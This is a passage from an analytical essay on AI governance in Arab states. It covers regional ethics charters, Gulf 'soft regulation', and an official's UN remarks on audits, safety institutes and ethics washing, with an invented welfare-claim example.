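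Governments would have to give up some of their power to a regional regulator and agree on what it should protect. Alkhoudi and colleagues ask who decides what counts as a regional value, and whom that decision leaves out. A binding regional code could also spread one government's restrictions to its neighbours. Alkhoudi and colleagues do not propose a regulator, and they say that no single approach fits every country.

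A common language may be a better basis for sharing data than for sharing laws. ESCWA's *Artificial Intelligence Futures for the Arab Region* (2025) describes investment in Arabic data and AI tools, including tools that work in different dialects, as one path the region could take. Benchiba-Savenius complains that the region's models concentrate on classical Arabic and miss differences between dialects. Countries could pool dialect data without first agreeing on a common AI law.

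### What regional bodies have done

Arab governments have agreed on several common texts, but the main ones on AI are advisory. An Arab working group on AI has been responsible for developing a unified strategy since 2019. The Arab League adopted one in January 2025, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt proposes Arab AI Council to unify policies*, but AICTO, an intergovernmental Arab technology organisation, dates the joint strategy to 2023.

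Two ethics charters followed in 2025. ALECSO, the Arab League's education, culture and science organisation, met in June to adopt one for its own fields. The League endorsed a more general charter in July, and a month later its secretary-general, Ahmed Aboul-Gheit, urged member states to adopt it, according to Lokmat Times' *Arab League urges stronger Arab cooperation in AI, increased investment*.

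In January 2026 Arab communications ministers adopted an ethical charter for AI and approved a permanent committee on AI and emerging technologies. An Arab League official quoted by The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, described the charter as "a guiding and advisory framework". Egypt's communications minister, Amr Talaat, has proposed a more ambitious body, a council of Arab ministers for AI, to unify policies and strengthen the region's voice abroad.

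The Gulf states have issued their own framework for personal data privacy and manual on AI ethics through the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), a bloc of six monarchies, according to Oman Observer's *GCC initiates steps for a joint action on economic reforms*. Bahrain adopted the manual in July 2025, as iGA's *Bahrain launches national AI policy and adopts GCC ethics manual* (2025) reports. *AI Governance in the GCC States*, a study of the six countries' AI strategies and related policies from 2018 to 2024, finds that they favour this kind of "soft regulation", which uses ethical principles in place of binding rules.

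Calls for closer alignment have continued. MBRSG's policy roadmap, *Charting AI Governance Future in the Arab Region* (February 2026), recommends clearer regulation and cross-border alignment. Its public summary names no authors, so it is better evidence of the School's position than of Salem's. In July, an Arab forum again presented harmonised regulation as a way to tackle common problems, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Arab Forum Calls for Accelerated Digital Transformation and Stronger AI Governance* (2026). AICTO's plan for 2027–2028 includes an observatory to track AI applications against the Arab strategy and charter.

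Advisory charters do little to help a company that needs permission to move data out of Egypt or a second certificate to sell in another country. Governments could help such firms by accepting each other's safety tests or certificates, while keeping their own laws and without creating a regional regulator. The Gulf states may be best placed to try this because they already share a privacy framework and an ethics manual.

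## Are ethics principles and audits enough to hold governments to account?

Safety tests are reliable only if competent people run them, whether the tests come from another country or examine a government's own systems. In April 2025 CEPA, the UN's committee on public administration, debated who should check how governments use AI. Arriagada Villouta, Santiso and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring transparency and accountability of artificial intelligence systems in public administration*, proposed a larger role for each country's supreme audit institution, its highest public auditor, which examines how government bodies spend money and perform.

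Salem, who was not yet a member of the committee, replied in *Role of Governments in ensuring transparency and accountability of artificial intelligence systems* that auditors would not be enough. The remarks are his fullest statement on public accountability in his own name, but they are only three pages long and contain more claims than evidence.

### Why audits can turn into ethics washing

Salem notes that governments both oversee and use AI. They have to write ethical principles and follow them, align with international frameworks, and check compliance inside and outside government. He adds that there is "no playbook yet on what works in which context".

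Citing the committee's paper, he then says that governments worldwide lack both good methods for assessing the risks of AI and practical ways to respond to them. The second gap includes AI assurance, meaning checks such as audits, tests and certification that show whether a system meets stated requirements. Salem says his School's research has found both gaps across the global South.

Salem's last premise is that many governments are short of skilled staff. Auditors who can't test a model can still confirm that a ministry has adopted principles and filled in a form, so the ministry passes its audit while its system keeps making the same mistakes. This is ethics washing, which means adopting ethical language or superficial checks without changing how AI is used. Salem does not call audits useless, but he thinks they may end up this way if they aren't part of a wider system of AI governance.

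The reasoning is plausible, but he cites no audit that turned out to be superficial. Alkhoudi and colleagues found a skills shortage in UAE companies, which is only indirect evidence about state auditors. Some auditors accept that they have to change. Suntharanurak (2025), who advises Thailand's state audit office, replied to the same paper in *Feedback on E/C.16/2025/4* and welcomed its acknowledgment that audit institutions must adapt so that they can audit AI.

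European auditors have since done such work together, as EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) shows. They had an advantage because Europe, unlike many of the governments Salem has in mind, has binding AI law to audit against.

### Do some countries give up safeguards on purpose?

Salem's most serious charge is that some countries in the global South are "intentionally sacrificing AI safeguards" because they believe safeguards stop them catching up with the leaders in AI. He names no country. He cites "our research", meaning seven projects he says he led over the previous two years, but does not say which of them supports the charge.

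The study of Arab AI companies may be one source of the argument for moving quickly. According to the Digital Watch transcript of the 2024 panel, Alkhoudi said many of the experts she interviewed wanted governance to come first, while others wanted to move as fast as possible because the region was being left behind. So some people in the field do argue for speed, but that doesn't show that a government acted on their argument.

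The motive is hard to prove because a country that chose to give up safeguards can look much the same from outside as one that has too few lawyers and engineers to write and enforce rules. A draft law that ministers dropped for this reason, or an official who said so, would be better evidence. Smart Dubai's 2019 case against fixed rules comes close, but Dubai was hardly lagging behind, and Salem does not accuse it of this.

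Salem's ties to governments may explain why he names none, but as a result no government has to answer the charge.

If Salem is right that governments gave up safeguards deliberately, the training he recommends is less promising. A lack of training did not cause that choice, and better-trained officials might only help governments carry it out more skilfully. Salem suggests applying CEPA's principles of public governance to these trade-offs, but no government has to follow them.

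### How far do the Gulf states rely on principles?

*AI Governance in the GCC States*, the study that describes the Gulf approach as "soft regulation", gives a clearer picture of the rules auditors would have to work with. One of its three authors works at Salem's School. The researchers coded the national AI strategies of all six Gulf monarchies and counted how many mention each ethical principle:

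| Principle | Strategies that mention it (out of six) |
|---|---|
| Privacy and data protection | 6 |
| Accountability | 5 |
| Transparency | 5 |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 4 |
| Human oversight and control | 3 |
| Robustness and safety | 3 |

These principles had little legal backing. None of the six states had a comprehensive AI law when the study ended in January 2025. All six had data-protection rules, but Kuwait's 2024 regulation covered only telecommunications and IT providers and left out the government's own use of data. In 2023, Dubai's international financial centre, a zone with its own regulations, set some of the firmer rules, which covered AI systems that process personal data. All six had backed UNESCO's voluntary recommendation on AI ethics, but none had joined the Council of Europe's binding AI treaty.

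The researchers warn that this approach could lead to ethics washing, and they find that civil society plays little part in Gulf AI policy. But they worked from documents, which can't show whether officials follow a voluntary code or ignore a binding law. The study is therefore good evidence that Gulf governments relied on principles, but much weaker evidence that they were insincere.

The same pattern extends beyond the Gulf. Alkhoudi told the 2024 panel that most countries in the Middle East and North Africa rely on flexible principles. This matters for Salem's argument because auditors usually compare what a body did with what it was required to do. If the only standard is a voluntary text such as the UAE's AI charter, an auditor can report that a ministry fell short of its own promises but may have no breach of law to report.

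### Three institutions and one benefit claim

Salem wants schools of government and AI safety institutes to share the lead with auditors. The schools would explain AI ethics to public bodies, train officials, study how governments behave in practice, and give everyone involved a safe space to discuss policy. AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that study the risks of AI systems. They would evaluate systems independently, develop test methods and standards, and advise on regulation.

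An invented case shows how the three could work together. Suppose a social affairs ministry buys a system that scores benefit claims and rejects those with low scores. Mariam, a widow, applies. Her records list two addresses because she moved in with her son. The system counts the two addresses as a sign of fraud and rejects her claim.

Governments have made mistakes of this kind. In a written statement to the same CEPA session, Public Services International, a global federation of public-sector unions, cited governments that had unlawfully cancelled welfare support because of flawed algorithms.

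Before the ministry signs the contract, a school of government could teach the purchasing team to ask which records the supplier used to build the system and how often it wrongly rejects people who have moved house. Once the system is running, the school's researchers could watch whether caseworkers ever overrule it, because caseworkers who approve every refusal within seconds provide no real oversight.

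The safety institute would test the system itself. Its staff could run several thousand old claims with known correct outcomes through the system and compare the error rates for widows, migrants and people with two addresses. They would repeat the test after each update. A government might first have to widen the institute's remit, since the best-known institutes, in Britain and the United States, mostly test the most advanced general-purpose models.

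The audit institution would then examine whether the ministry had legal authority to automate refusals, acted on the test results, kept records and saved the money it had promised to. The auditors could use the institute's test method and send staff to the school for training, which is roughly what Salem means by "complementarities" between the three.

With this help, an audit of the ministry would be much harder to fake. But Salem's list of tasks doesn't include reopening Mariam's claim. The auditors might find the fault a year later and recommend changes, and she could still be without her money.

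No Arab government appears to have a dedicated AI safety institute as of December 2026, so Arab states could not yet put the full proposal into practice. The nearest equivalent is a UNESCO-sponsored centre for AI research and ethics in Riyadh, whose statute the Saudi Cabinet approved in August 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* (2026). The centre is financially and administratively independent and aims to support research and raise awareness of ethics, according to the Saudi news site Akhbaar 24 (2026). Neither aim involves testing government systems. The UAE's new federal AI authority checks compliance, but it is not independent of the programmes it checks.

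### What Salem's own projects have produced

Salem's most practical step towards AI assurance has been to train assessors. The IEEE certifies AI systems through its CertifAIEd programme. According to the IEEE, an organisation first compares its system with the programme's ethical criteria, and authorised assessors then evaluate it independently. Certified systems can carry the IEEE's mark.

The School held its first assessor course in May 2023. About 25 people from 12 government bodies and companies in the UAE completed it, a necessary step towards becoming assessors, according to the School's announcement (MBRSG, 2023). Salem said the course would give leaders "a practical method of AI ethical assessment". The School developed another course with the UAE's federal AI office and scheduled it for May 2025 (MBRSG, 2025). Neither announcement reports how many government systems the graduates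 have assessed, or whether any failed.

Salem told the 2024 panel that the training produces experts "authorized to assess the ethical implications of artificial intelligence in their workplace". Insiders know a system well and can raise problems early. They are less suited to holding their employer to account, because an official who gives a poor assessment to a project the minister favours may suffer for it. Mariam would have more reason to trust an assessor from outside the ministry.

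The teaching also has close ties to the policies that graduates may have to assess. One of the trainers, Andrew Collinge, led the development of Dubai's AI principles, according to a course brochure from MBRSG (2025). He is very well placed to explain the principles but may be less suited to teaching students about their flaws.

The Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness initiative (GRASP) works on the two gaps Salem described. It is an online map that links AI risks to ways of reducing them. The School launched it in Paris in February 2025 with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI. The map draws on an analysis of more than 80 types of risk and over 200 solutions (ITEdgeNews, 2025). *AI safety solutions mapping*, a post on the OECD's AI site, lists audit frameworks and tools that monitor a system while it runs among the solutions for discrimination.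 Both the frameworks and the tools could help Mariam's ministry.

Salem lists GRASP among the projects he led, but ITEdgeNews names Cyrus Hodes, a fellow at the School, as its leader. *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* (Hodes and Corruble, 2025) says Salem and Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, of a French AI safety centre, led the project support.

Hodes and Corruble also explain that the map mainly lists solutions and does not comprehensively rate how well they work. An official could use it to find a test for bias without learning whether the test works well. Hodes and Corruble suggest that risks with few or no listed solutions probably need attention from policymakers. But they had limited resources and chose which topics to cover first, so a lack of listed solutions could also mean that the researchers had not yet covered that topic.

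Two training projects are larger but less specific. In February 2025 the School and the UN Development Programme agreed to train policymakers and develop frameworks for evaluating AI ethics, according to UNDP (2025). The announcement describes plans, and Salem gives no results when he mentions the project to CEPA.

According to Al Bayan, the free course that the School announced in November 2026 covers digital transformation and AI, with Oxford University and UNESCO as partners. It aims to reach 25 million people, a million times the size of the first assessor class. Even if it reached only a small fraction of them, many more caseworkers might learn to question a computer's answer. The course would not make them auditors, which is presumably why the School also offers specialised assessor courses.

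### Who could make the ministry change its decision?

The three institutions in Salem's proposal usually depend on the state for money, and often for their senior appointments. Salem describes safety institutes as both government-supported and independent, but does not explain how they would stay independent. A fixed budget, a director whom ministers can't easily dismiss and a right to publish would help, and many audit institutions have such protections in law. A school under a ruler's patronage is less able to criticise that ruler's government.

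The proposal would also give a leading role to schools like Salem's. The tasks he sets for them closely match work his School already does, and he openly listed its projects in the remarks. His experience is relevant because he has seen what officials do and don't understand about AI. But he does not consider whether universities or civil-society groups could do some of the work more freely.

He does not discuss courts, parliaments, the press or a citizen's right to appeal, which is a bigger omission. He may well support these checks, since he was commenting on someone else's paper and had no need to repeat all of it. But he asked whether national audit institutions are sufficient, and both of the institutions he added are usually part of government or close to it.

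The UN Committee of Experts on Public Administration itself went further in *Ensuring transparency and accountability of artificial intelligence systems in public administration* (2025). It said governments should let people challenge algorithmic decisions and seek redress, including in court. It also said they should support investigative journalism and civil-society oversight, and explain publicly how their systems work. Its conclusions on AI mention neither schools of government nor safety institutes.

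In July 2025 the UN's Economic and Social Council adopted a resolution on the committee's report, but it did not include all of these broader ideas. Its passage on AI deals only with audit institutions. It encourages their world body, INTOSAI, to write guidelines for its members' own use of AI and to develop common approaches to auditing AI in government.

An Arab auditor is well placed to take up the task of checking how ministries use AI. Mohamed El-Faisal Youssef, who heads Egypt's audit authority, chairs INTOSAI, according to Du's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing*. He also chaired the session on AI at INTOSAI's congress, but it covered how auditors can use AI in their own work, not how they can check ministries' use of it.

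Public disclosure would let people outside the state do some of the checking. *AI in Public Sector* (2026), from the UNESCO CSO and Academic Network on AI Ethics and Policy, offers a template for publishing information about the AI that public bodies use. If the ministry published this information, a journalist could learn that it scores claims automatically, and Mariam's lawyer would know what to ask for. The School's AI Atlas could serve a similar purpose if the public can see it.

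Salem's best reply would be that enforcement achieves little until governments have people who can carry it out. A judge who asks why the system refused Mariam needs the ministry to have kept the records and to be able to explain them. If nobody there can explain them, the judge may receive a confident but useless answer, and the right to appeal becomes another kind of ethics washing. Salem's 2017 proposals for giving people more control over their data also suggest he cares about individual rights.

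This is a good argument for training but a weak one for delaying enforcement. Dubai's transport authority, which made the city's ethics tool mandatory for its own systems, accounted for most of the early assessments. The authority may have been unusually keen, but its record suggests that an obligation can lead an organisation to develop skills sooner than it otherwise would.

Some protections also need very little technical skill. The ministry could tell Mariam that a computer had scored her claim and let her ask for a person to decide it again. A caseworker with her file and the power to overrule the system could phone her and find out about the second address.
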